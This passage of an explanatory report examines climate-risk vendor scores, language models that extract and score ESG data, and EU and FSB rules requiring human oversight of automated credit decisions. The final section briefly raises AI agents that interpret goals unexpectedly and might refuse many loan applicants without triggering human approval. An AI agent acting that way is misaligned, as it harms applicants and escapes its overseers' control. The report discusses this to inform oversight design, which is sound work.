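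For a 1-in-100-year flood, the models' agreement index was only 24 percent. The index is the area that both models flag divided by the area that at least one of them flags. The Doss-Gollin Lab's *New PNAS Paper on the Need for Transparent Climate-Risk Research* (2026) wrongly presents this as disagreement over 76 percent of Los Angeles properties, because the index excludes land that neither model flags.

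First Street flagged 1.91 times as much land as the Irvine model. Together with the index, this implies that the land flagged by both was about 56 percent of the Irvine model's total but only about 29 percent of First Street's. If the Irvine model is right and buildings are spread evenly, a lender that charged more for every building in First Street's flood zone would be wrong about roughly seven in ten.

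The two models gave similar totals for the whole county, with 495,000 people at risk according to First Street and 425,000 according to the Irvine model, but their estimates for individual municipalities typically differed about fourfold. A bank with mortgages across the county might therefore get a reasonable total for its portfolio from either model and still misjudge the risk on many of the loans.

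The non-profit CarbonPlan found a similar pattern in 2024 when it compared two vendors, Jupiter and XDI. In a sample of 128 California post offices, the vendors agreed on only 12 percent of locations where fire risk would rise, according to Insurance Journal. CarbonPlan had asked nine firms for data, but the other seven declined or did not reply.

First Street disputes that the Irvine model is better. Its researcher Jeremy Porter told Smart Cities Dive that the study used an old version of First Street's data, and that First Street's model matched past flood claims in Los Angeles slightly better than the Irvine model did. Brett Sanders, who co-wrote the study, answered that claims are an imperfect test because many Californians with flood insurance live outside flood zones. The disagreement is hard to settle because the city has not had an extreme flood for a long time.

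### What to ask about a score

A score of 70 out of 100 does not by itself show whether a property faces frequent small losses or a rare disaster. A 10 percent yearly chance of losing $100,000 and a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million both give an expected loss of $10,000 a year, but the warehouse's owner might cover the first loss out of ordinary income and default on the loan after the second. The score also does not show how much it would change under other reasonable assumptions. Four of GARP's 13 vendors give clients no measure of uncertainty.

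GARP, Steinberg and Kelly all publish questions or requirements for vendors. These are some that a bank could put to one about the warehouse:

| Question | What the answer can expose |
|---|---|
| Which coordinates did you use? | A building in the wrong city or in the sea |
| Does the flood depth allow for levees, pumps and drains? | Floods that the defences would stop, or defences that exist only in the model |
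| Does the fire score include vegetation? | A wildfire warning where nothing can burn |
| What floor height and type of building did you assume? | A damage estimate for a different building |
| How much does the result change with another elevation map or damage curve? | A score that depends on one doubtful input |
| Which real floods have you tested the model on, and where? | Good results from places unlike this one |
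| Which losses do you leave out? | Power cuts, blocked roads and lost suppliers |

A loan officer who knows no hydrology can check some of the answers by looking at a map or asking the owner how high the floor is. The questions about elevation maps and past floods need a specialist, because an officer who asks them may not recognise a poor answer.

### Evidence that users trust scores too much

All these comparisons show that models disagree, but there is much less evidence on whether the people who use them trust them too much.

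According to RISMedia (2025), a large experiment by the property website Redfin found that buyers who saw flood-risk estimates became more likely to search for safer homes. Homes flagged as high risk sold for about 1 percent less than their market value. These results alone don't show over-trust, because following a correct score is appropriate reliance. To detect over-trust, researchers would need to know which scores were wrong and whether buyers followed them.

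Many buyers evidently do not rule out a home because it has a high risk score. *Climate Risk Isn't Stopping Home Buyers* (2026), a press release from the listing site Realtor.com, reports that shoppers in some of the most expensive American markets still consider high-risk homes even when there are safer ones nearby. They may be ignoring the risk, or accepting it in return for something like a sea view.

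There is even less evidence about professionals. Schubert and colleagues write that financial firms and federal insurance programmes adopted such data rapidly and with little apparent concern about its flaws, but they do not measure this. There are also signs of caution. Investors commissioned Steinberg's study because they found vendors hard to evaluate, and Kelly observes that physical climate risk features more in banks' published reports than in their calculations of how much capital to hold.

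GARP accidentally tested how vendors handle a location error when it left out a minus sign in one property's coordinates, which moved the building from Scotland to the North Sea. Some vendors noticed and asked what to do, and some used the postal address to correct the position. Others reported the hazards at the incorrect location.

A bank could test its own staff the same way by planting a few errors, such as a wildfire warning for an industrial estate, and counting how many its analysts catch. In the closest existing experiment, by Beck and colleagues, the participants who checked carbon figures from company reports were online volunteers, not bank analysts.

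### Why Zillow removed its scores

Zillow used to show First Street's scores for flood, fire, wind, heat and air quality on its listings. It removed them on 14 November 2025, after a complaint from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, a database of homes for sale that brokers and agents fund. Zillow now links to First Street's website instead.

Zillow said it removed the climate data to meet the varying requirements of listing services. The Californian service told Real Estate News (*Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?*, 2025) that its rules had not changed, but it had also asked Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com to take down flood probabilities and maps. It did not object to links or to simple scores without probabilities.

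Its chief executive, Art Carter, had seen whole neighbourhoods given a 50 percent chance of flooding that year, though some had not flooded for 40 to 50 years, according to Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Removes "Suspicious" Climate Data From Listings*. If the yearly chance had really been 50 percent, the odds of 40 years without a flood would be about one in a trillion, so Carter had good reason to doubt those figures. The same argument is weak against more typical scores. A home with a 1 percent yearly chance of flooding has a 67 percent chance of staying dry for 40 years, so a dry history is little evidence that the score is wrong.

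First Street's chief executive, Matthew Eby, told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Carrier Management, that the company's scores show how exposed a building's location is, not how likely the building is to be damaged. Many buyers probably assume otherwise. A house whose ground floor is three feet above the ground can stand in two feet of water undamaged and still get a bad score. This may explain some of the high probabilities in places without recorded floods, since people may not report shallow flooding that does no damage.

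Sellers and agents complained that the scores hurt sales and that owners could not challenge them. In 2026 Nebraska's attorney general sued First Street. The *Complaint* alleges that the company presents speculative predictions as fact, does not disclose how uncertain they are and refuses to consider owners' corrections.

On the other side, 16 members of Congress argued in a letter (Office of Rep. Casten, 2026) that buyers need the best available data before they buy, even though the scores have "room for improvement". They pointed out that buyers often don't learn what insurance will cost until late in a purchase. Insurers already use similar models to set premiums, so removing a score from a listing hides it from the buyer without making the house cheaper to insure.

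Redfin kept the scores but lets sellers ask for their removal if they think the information is wrong. However, a seller whose bad score is accurate has as much reason to ask as one whose score is wrong. It would be better to let owners submit evidence, such as a survey of the floor height, and have First Street recalculate the score.

### What disagreement is worth

Some of the disagreement between vendors' scores cannot be eliminated, because nobody can know exactly how often a rare flood will strike a particular street in 2050. Steinberg considers the variety valuable where each vendor's method is sound, since it shows the investor several plausible futures.

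Climate scientists have long averaged the results of many models, and over large areas the average generally does better than any single model. How much an investor gains from averaging vendors depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If the errors of seven vendors are equally large and unrelated, the average has a typical error 62 percent smaller than one vendor's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 24 percent. The vendors share climate data and in some cases damage curves, so their actual reduction may be closer to 24 percent. Averaging also helps little with plain errors, such as a wildfire score for industrial Singapore, which makes the average worse.

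A bank can also use disagreement between vendors to decide which buildings to inspect. An inspection is probably a low priority if six vendors all expect a building to stay dry. But if three expect a metre of water and three expect none, a surveyor's visit could be far more useful than a score from a seventh vendor.

The best argument for private scores is that the official alternative can be poor. FEMA's flood maps omit some causes of flooding, and the agency updates them too rarely to keep up with new building and a changing climate. Roychowdhury, Bareket-Shavit and colleagues (2024) compared FEMA's flood map for California State University, Long Beach, with a model from the flood specialist Fathom. FEMA's flood zone mostly follows the river and nearby canals, while Fathom's covers much more urban land.

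The Irvine researchers estimate that 425,000 people in Los Angeles are at risk, which the mapping company Esri says is 10 to 40 times what government maps imply. Although the researchers criticised First Street's data, they broadly agree with it about the size of the problem, and both put the risk far higher than the official maps do. A lender that dropped private scores and went back to those maps would probably overlook most of the people at risk. First Street's data are very likely the better guide for the county as a whole, but this does not make them reliable for a single house.

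### Open methods

In *Unlocking the benefits of transparent and reusable science for climate risk management*, published in the journal PNAS in January 2026, 24 researchers call for more openness. Pollack, Auermuller and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders need to examine the methods closely because they can rarely check the projections against events. The likelihood of extreme weather is the hardest part to verify, since the climate is changing and past records are a poor guide. The later steps, from weather to flood and from flood to damage, are easier to test in principle, but often nobody has collected the data.

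A review of the most-cited studies in leading climate-risk journals from 2021 and 2022 found that only 4 percent fully shared their data and code. About 90 percent of those that did not share gave no reason. The review recommends that journals enforce their own rules, and that researchers cite the data and software they use and explain anything they hold back.

These recommendations are for academics and public bodies, and the paper leaves vendors to a separate debate. Banks would benefit indirectly because they could compare a vendor's score with an open model's. Jupiter's chief scientist, Josh Hacker, told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Insurance Journal, that a business has to protect some of its methods, although Jupiter publishes peer-reviewed papers and tells customers where it has less confidence. As a compromise, Steinberg proposes that vendors run their models on the same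 test cases and publish the results without revealing how the models work.

Public models can be expensive. Harvard law professor Susan Crawford estimates that new national flood maps for the United States would cost $3 billion to $12 billion, according to Carrier Management. Open code also helps only people who can understand it, and few banks employ hydrologists.

### What a bank can check itself

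Banks already have staff who test credit models before anyone uses them. Kelly argues that these teams cannot rebuild a flood model, because most banks lack experts in weather, rivers and buildings. But they can require the vendor to list its choices at each step, explain where the model is unreliable and show how much the result changes under reasonable alternatives. If switching to another damage curve halves a warehouse's expected loss, the bank knows to ask an engineer about the building before it pays for a better climate model.

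The bank can also compare scores with real floods. It can learn almost nothing from one building, but if 10,000 buildings are each scored as having a 1 percent yearly chance of flooding, about 100 should flood in an average year. If the bank counts 300 a year over a long period, the scores are too low. Neighbouring buildings flood together, so the bank needs data from many years or many separate regions before the count is reliable.

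A single flood can still test part of the model. The bank can ask the vendor to enter the rain that fell and check whether the model predicts flooding in the streets that went under water. This tests the local steps on which the two Los Angeles models differed, though it does not show how often such rain will return. The bank's borrowers can supply much of the data, including water depth, repair costs and how long the business stayed shut.

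Steinberg considers most vendors' methods good enough for initial screening and regulatory disclosure, but not for deciding how much to invest in a particular site. For large decisions, he recommends inspections and an independent review. A bank could follow this advice by using scores to sort thousands of loans, then sending an engineer to the few properties where a wrong score would be expensive. It should also inspect a random sample of buildings with good scores, because visiting only the buildings that the vendor flags would reveal false alarms but not the flood risks that the vendor missed.

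## Sustainability ratings and reports read by language models

An ESG rating scores a company's environmental, social and governance record or risks. It is harder to check than a bank's flood scores, which the bank can eventually compare with real floods, because no later event shows what the right rating was. Analysts now use language models to read the company reports behind these ratings, and often have no agreed answer to check the output against.

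### How two raters reach opposite verdicts

A rating agency decides which subjects to include, such as emissions, labour practices or lobbying (the scope), which indicators to use for each subject (the measurement), and how much each subject counts (the weights). If s is the company's score on a subject and w is the subject's weight, then

rating = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Suppose two agencies score the same food company on labour practices. Each year 8 percent of its staff leave, far fewer than at its competitors, but employees took it to court 12 times last year, far more often than usual. Rater A judges labour practices by staff turnover and rater B by court cases. The scores, out of 100, are invented.

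| Subject | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 60 | 50% | 60 | 40% |
| Labour practices | 90 | 50% | 20 | 40% |
| Lobbying | Not included | – | 30 | 20% |
| **Rating** | **75** | | **38** | |

A fund that requires a rating of at least 50 would buy the shares if it used rater A and avoid them if it used rater B. Most of the gap comes from measurement, since rater B's rating would rise to 66 if it also used turnover. Weights matter less here, since rater A's rating would still be 69 if it cut the weight of labour practices to 30 percent.

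Two raters can judge a company's treatment of workers by different indicators, such as staff turnover and court cases, without either making a mistake. Low turnover may mean that staff are content or that there are no other jobs nearby. Frequent court cases may reflect bad treatment or a country where workers can afford to sue. Even if a language model read every page of the company's report correctly, that would not settle which indicator to use.

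Real ratings differ for similar reasons. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings that six agencies gave 924 companies in 2014. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weights that best reproduced each rating. Measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, scope for 38 percent and weights for 6 percent. Data from 2017 gave very similar results.

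The correlation between pairs of agencies' ESG ratings averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Berg and colleagues explain that creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, while ideas of good ESG performance depend on values. Their data are old, but *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026), from the capital-markets trade body ICMA, still reports low correlations. Opposite verdicts like those in the example are rare, according to the journal's summary of Berg and colleagues' work. More often, investors cannot tell leading companies from average ones.

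Many agencies also score a company relative to its industry, so the score depends on which competitors they choose. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, give the example of British American Tobacco, which Refinitiv classes as a food and drink company and MSCI as a tobacco company. Agencies that agree on the industry may still choose different competitors. In 2014 S&P's tobacco group had nine companies, while MSCI's had 36.

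In a simulation with data from Refinitiv and S&P, these choices produced about 30 percent of the disagreement over whole industries when differences in measurement were small. They matter less for individual companies. Differences in how agencies rate whole industries explained 4.7 percent of the variation in companies' overall ratings, while differences over particular companies explained about 21 percent. For environmental ratings, the figures were 10 percent and about 19 percent.

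Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Market for ESG Ratings* argues that disagreement between raters can reflect useful specialisation when it comes from differences in scope. An investor who cares about lobbying, for instance, needs an agency that covers it. But this also means that there is no single correct rating on which a developer can train a model. A model trained on rater A's ratings would learn to give the food company 75, and would be 37 points out when tested against rater B's.

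The model could also learn a rater's biases. Berg and colleagues found that a company with a high score in one category was more likely to get high scores from the same agency in the others. This halo effect explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores after the researchers controlled for company and category.

### From a long report to a score

Sustainability reports often run to hundreds of pages of text, tables and charts. A system that reads one usually starts with retrieval, searching for passages relevant to a question such as "What is the staff turnover?" It then extracts data from those passages, for example 8 percent in 2025. The model can then score the data against a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark, and draft a paragraph for the analyst.

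Early mistakes carry through to the end. If a report's 8 percent figure covers only staff in Europe and the model applies it to the whole company, the resulting score and paragraph will both be wrong, even though the paragraph cites a real page.

Models can also sort phrases from many reports by topic. In *ESGSenticNet*, Ong, Mao and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary from 1,679 reports by companies listed in Singapore. Software picked out phrases such as "halve carbon emission" and GPT-4o helped assign them to topics. People checked 500 phrases and found more than 86 percent under the right topic. Such a dictionary can show that a company writes about halving its emissions, but not whether it has done so.

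How well a model performs depends on what the analyst asks it to do. Anyone with the report can check whether it gives a turnover of 8 percent. They can check a labour score only after someone has chosen a rubric, and an overall rating only after someone has also chosen the scope, weights and peers.

### Answers that the report does not support

In *ESG-Bench*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 270 questions with checkable answers about 94 company reports published between 2020 and 2024. The model had to give an answer, the page it came from, and whether the information was in text, a table or a graphic. Two doctoral students in economics, sustainability or a related field checked each answer against the report, and a third settled disagreements.

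| Annotators' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 126 | 46.7% |
| Incomplete | 94 | 34.8% |
| Made up or unsupported by the report | 42 | 15.6% |
| Model found no answer, but the report had one | 8 | 3.0% |

These error rates are a poor guide to current tools because GPT-4o is much weaker than today's leading models and the researchers deliberately varied the wording of questions to provoke unsupported answers. The kinds of error are more informative. Of the 144 faulty answers, 102 left out some or all of the information. An analyst who opens the cited page can catch an invented figure but may not discover that another page has the rest of the answer.

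Sun and colleagues also trained three small models to work in four steps: identify the topic of the question, find relevant passages, decide whether they contain an answer, and then give it or reply "Not provided". On 300 test questions from reports outside the training data, the best model's accuracy rose from 76 to 96 percent, and the other two reached 90 and 92 percent. Training on questions and answers without these steps improved only one of the three models and lowered the accuracy of the other two, from 71 to 63 percent and from 81 to 80 percent.

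### Why agreement between models proves little

*Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (Kokubu, 2026) compared four models on reports by ten Japanese companies. Each model scored the companies from 1 to 5 on how explicit their emission targets were, how well they tracked progress, and how closely they followed outside standards. GPT-5.5 ran with its full reasoning setting, which makes a model work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran without extended reasoning.

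GPT-5.5's scores differed from the other models' by 0.38 points on average. The scores were identical in 64 percent of comparisons and two points apart in 2 percent. GPT-5.5 cost about 85 cents per company, compared with 15 cents for the other three models together. Kokubu concludes that heavy reasoning does not materially improve this kind of scoring.

The study cannot establish whether GPT-5.5's reasoning helped, because it had no expert scores to compare the models with. The small differences between GPT-5.5 and the other models could mean that its reasoning corrected errors or introduced them. Kokubu acknowledges that the comparison also mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences between the companies' models.

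The small differences are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because most scores were high, with an average of 4.35. Two models that picked 4 or 5 at random would differ by 0.5 points on average and never by two. A version of the kappa statistic that gives partial credit for near misses averaged 0.65 for outside standards, but 0.36 for targets and 0.30 for progress. The models agreed better on how companies ranked, with an average correlation of 0.71.

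Even perfect agreement among the four models would not prove that their scores were right, because they all read the same 20 to 30 preselected passages per company. If each model misread one passage in ten and their errors were unrelated, all four would misread the same passage only once in 10,000 cases. But if the selection left out an essential page in 5 percent of cases, all four could give the same wrong answer in each of those cases. Flood-risk vendors that share a faulty elevation map can also agree on a wrong answer.

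All four models also get their information from the company. Kokubu notes that the rubric assesses what a company writes, not whether it is true, and that a model cannot detect greenwashing without outside data on the company's operations. A false claim with a clear target, a table of results and the right references could get top marks from all four.

Disagreement between models is still useful for deciding which companies to review first. Kokubu suggests sending a company to a human reviewer when the spread between models exceeds a threshold, as it did for three of the ten companies. The analyst should also review a random sample of the rest, since the models may share errors.

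### Comparing models with experts

Expert scores would be a better test, though still an imperfect one. Kokubu cites a 2025 study by Wu, Hu and Wang in which language models' scores agreed meaningfully but imperfectly with those of human experts. Some of the disagreement may come from the experts, since the agencies in the study by Berg and colleagues also employ people who know the subject, and their ratings differ widely.

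A fairer test would have several experts score the same report with the same rubric, because comparing the model with a single expert would not distinguish the model's errors from that expert's habits. If two experts differ by 0.6 points on average and the model differs from each of them by 0.6, it is about as close to them as they are to each other. If the model differs from each by 1.2, the gap is clearly larger than the experts' own disagreement.

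*Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and AI build shared datasets for testing ratings. Language models would extract data from company reports, and experts would check it. Researchers would then apply an agency's own method to the checked data and compare the result with the agency's rating. If the method is the same, any difference should come from the data. This is a sensible way to find errors without first agreeing on what a good company is.

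The researchers tried it on one company, the electronics manufacturer Luxshare. Three AI agents filled in 527 metrics from its 2024 sustainability report, and an expert with more than five years of experience checked them all. People corrected or supplemented 56 records.

The new dataset and MSCI's rating of Luxshare differed on two main points. MSCI had given the company 6.1 for chemical safety, but the researchers thought 5 to 5.5 was fairer because Luxshare had published no plan to phase out hazardous substances. MSCI had also deducted 1.2 points over executive pay, while the dataset indicated no deduction because Luxshare disclosed total pay. The researchers blamed an ambiguous definition, but the one they quote requires separate figures for salary, bonuses and pensions, which supports MSCI's deduction. An expert who checked only whether the report gave a total would have wrongly confirmed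 that no deduction was due.

The MSCI rating applied from November 2023 to May 2024, so MSCI could not have used a report covering all of 2024. Some of the differences may simply reflect a change at the company.

The proposal includes a score for how far users can trust a dataset. With equal weights it is

τ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (C + R + I − S) / 4.

C stands for the credibility of the sources, R for the reliability of the process, I for cooperation between people and AI, and S for self-serving purpose. Each should lie between 0 and 1, so τ can only range from 0.44 to 0.68. Luxshare's dataset scored 0.56, the midpoint of that range.

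Several parts of the formula work against its purpose:

- Disagreement between the expert and the AI agents raises R. With perfect agreement, the part of R that covers human checking would have fallen from 1.17, already above its supposed maximum, to 0.5.
- Data from outside the company lowers C, although Cai and colleagues call such data essential.
- Keeping the people who build the dataset separate from those who evaluate it raises S and so lowers the total, although the paper recommends this separation.

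These look like errors the researchers could correct, but until they do, a high score does not justify checking a dataset less. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the framework at scale and have no method for setting the weights.

### What an organisation stops noticing

What an organisation learns about a company also depends on the questions it gives the model. Suppose a mining company's report has 40 pages on emissions and one sentence about a village whose wells have run dry. If the organisation gives the model 30 questions about emissions and none about local water supplies, the summary will not mention the village, however accurately the model reads the report.

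Othman and Spence (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Adding fuel to the misinformed flames?*, a King's College London blog post. They start from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people must simplify a complex world because their information and their ability to process it are limited. They argue that with AI, much of this simplification happens before a manager sees anything. A manager assessing a supply chain works with estimated emissions, supplier categories and risk scores, and may lose sight of questions that are hard to compute, such as irreversible damage or duties to future generations.

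In an interview for Eco-Business' *How can sustainability leaders navigate the risks and opportunities of using AI?*, Louise Drake of the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership says that the data behind AI often lacks local background knowledge that nobody has written down. Drake advises students to ask whose voices are missing from the data.

Both pieces are arguments and present no measurements. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare what organisations notice with and without AI, for example by giving two teams the same company to assess and counting the problems each team raises.

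Measurements of the ratings themselves, however, show a similar imbalance. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* classified more than 2,000 metrics from eight rating products. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the products use more than 20 metrics on average for corporate governance but fewer than five for biodiversity or community relations. About 68 percent of all metrics cover policies and activities that companies report about themselves. *The limitations of ESG data* (2025), an account of the same study by the campaign group Electronics Watch, reports that the share is over 80 percent for labour and human rights, with no input from supply-chain workers.

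The OECD figures describe the ratings, not the effect of AI on them. People chose these metrics, and a team of analysts using the same list would neglect the same village. AI could worsen the imbalance by answering the existing questions for thousands of companies at very low cost. It could also reduce the imbalance, because a language model can read local newspapers, court records and union reports in languages the analysts don't know, though this would still favour places where somebody publishes such material. In Sustainable Investor's *Evolving Roles For Humans and Robots in ESG Analysis*, an article about older text-reading software, an investment manager points out that large companies attract far more coverage than small ones.

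### Treating the output as a cited draft

Analysts can treat the output of these models as a draft. The model cites a page or passage for each statement, and an analyst confirms, corrects or deletes the statement. ESG-Bench and the Japanese study both required the models to cite their evidence. Sustainable Investor describes a similar division of labour with the older software, which gathers and sorts information while analysts decide what it means. In the same article, a manager at S&P Global says that "a person and a machine will always beat the machine", but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with a machine did not always outperform the machine alone.

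The tests in this section measured the output of models, not how sustainability analysts or auditors use it. The experiment by Beck and colleagues comes closer to measuring that use. Its participants accepted more wrong carbon figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. An analyst's screen should therefore make rejecting a statement as easy as accepting it, for example by letting the analyst mark it as doubtful and correct it later.

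Some findings from lending probably carry over to sustainability analysis. Loan evaluators improved on the model when they had both its explanations and a full file to check them against. A sustainability analyst needs the whole report and some outside sources, not just the quoted passage. Lenders also gained most from human judgement when people had information the model lacked. An analyst who has visited the factory or spoken to the union can add more than one who only rereads the page the model cited.

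Lenders' methods for measuring overrides only partly apply to sustainability ratings. A bank can eventually count how many borrowers repaid after an officer overrode the model. A sustainability team can similarly test factual changes by having two people check a sample against the report. But if an analyst raises a labour score from 40 to 60, there is no repayment or default to show whether the analyst or the model was right. The team can only record the reason and see whether colleagues who apply the same rubric agree.

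Because so many of the errors in ESG-Bench were omissions, the analyst also needs a way to find what the draft leaves out. The analyst could list the company's most important issues before opening the draft, then search the report for any that the draft omits. For the mining company, the list would include water, so the analyst would find the sentence about the village. This takes longer than confirming citations, so a team might do it only for its largest investments and a random sample of the others.

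Writing such a list takes experience of what companies tend to leave out. Eco-Business reports that companies have been cutting junior and mid-level sustainability jobs as AI takes over tasks such as reporting, and Drake considers it a challenge to find a new training ground for the skills that remain. The accounting firm's staff lost track of steps that their software performed, and junior analysts who only confirm drafts could end up in a similar position because they would mostly read pages that a model had already selected.

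## Legal and supervisory duties to keep a human check

Several laws and supervisors call for a person to take part when a lender uses a model to help refuse someone a loan. Lenders therefore have less choice than sustainability teams, which can decide for themselves how closely to check an AI's draft.

Suppose the owner of the bakery is a sole trader in Germany. The bank's model scores the application below the cut-off, a loan officer clicks "confirm", and the bank sends the refusal. The rules differ on how much the officer must do before confirming, and some do not require an officer.

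### When a signature counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that seriously affects them and is based solely on automated processing. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law allows it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let applicants give their own view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

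Under the 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a bank cannot avoid these duties just by having someone sign every refusal. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An officer who confirms the refusal without opening the bakery's file would not meet that standard, so the decision would still be solely automated.

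The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept secret how it weighted each factor. It argued that it only supplied information, while lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

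Without this ruling, applicants could have been left with no explanation from either the agency or the lender. The agency would have said that it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Override rates are useful evidence but are not conclusive. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a poor score and officers approve ten of them. The officers may have read every file and found ten exceptions, or they may have opened only a few. A lender has a better argument that its officers make the decisions if they read every file, but it needs records of their work to prove that they did.

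### What the lender has to explain

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit too weak. The Court decided that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving them a complicated formula is not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

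In the bakery's case, the bank could explain that the score would have been 91 instead of 80 without the lawsuit. The owner would then see that the model had misjudged a quarrel with a landlord. Such an explanation lets the applicant act as a second checker, with soft information and a strong reason to use it. However, it helps only with wrongful refusals, since applicants seldom complain about being wrongly approved.

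The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers more decisions than Article 22. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review. But the directive only covers consumer credit, generally up to €100,000, so it would not protect a baker who borrows to buy an oven for the bakery.

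### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also regulates how companies design the system. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from systems for detecting fraud. Article 14 requires the developer to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
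- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- interrupt the system or stop it.

Article 26 requires the bank, as the user of the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The officer in the bakery's case would therefore need to know that the model records a lawsuit only as yes or no, and have the power to approve the loan anyway.

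Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer has to catch. A bank could hold a training course, install an override button and reasonably claim to comply, even if nobody ever pressed the button. It is also uncertain how much awareness of automation bias helps, because the sceptics who did better in Beck's experiment had not been taught to be sceptical.

These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed and does not depend on the standards, so companies should not count on another delay.

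The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

A larger gap is that a credit model on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 is subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that installs a model in November 2027 might therefore use it for years without having to comply with Article 14. Lenders usually retrain their credit models, and they may disagree with supervisors about whether training on new loans counts as a significant design change. The exemption also gives lenders a reason to keep an old model when a better one is available.

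Some lenders' systems may not count as AI under the AI Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that German banks mostly use fixed if-then rules to assess credit. The GDPR does not make this distinction, so its Article 22 can apply to both simple rules and neural networks.

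### Human approval that depends on risk

Financial supervisors are concerned with the bank's safety as well as the applicant's rights. On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the largest economies, published 12 practices for using AI. Four cover company-wide governance, and eight follow an AI system from its first assessment to its retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

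The FSB ties the amount of human oversight to how important and risky the use is, and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, the Greek outlet Infocom reports. It does not ask for a person in every decision. It pays particular attention to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent needs a person's approval, which CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* lists among the changes from the draft.

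The draft that the FSB (2026) put out for comment in June gave financial transactions above a set threshold as an example of actions that need approval, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). That works for payments, but refusing a loan moves no money, so an agent with only a transaction threshold could refuse a thousand applicants without triggering an approval. A lender therefore also needs approval triggers based on the harm to the customer.

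In its June draft, the FSB suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". It dropped this idea from the final version and now warns that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change matters for oversight because managers usually give more freedom to employees with a good record. According to the passages PYMNTS quotes, an agent's actions and abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. Six months of correct refusals are then weaker evidence of what the agent will do next month.

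The FSB's practices are not binding, so a bank could ignore them without breaking the law, though its supervisor might ask why. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend the draft as an international standard. The industry association GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to maintain that position and not let the practices or case studies become prescriptive rules.

In May 2026, officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, asked for more human involvement in lending. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, said that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at several points in the process, not just at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks could automate identity checks and fraud detection to a high degree, but should keep at least a minimum of "human on the loop". Both spoke to Bloomberg,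 whose article The Business Times republished as *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Their remarks are not rules, but they indicate what supervisors may ask about. Checks at several points would help in the bakery's case if one came before the model had reduced the lawsuit to a "yes".

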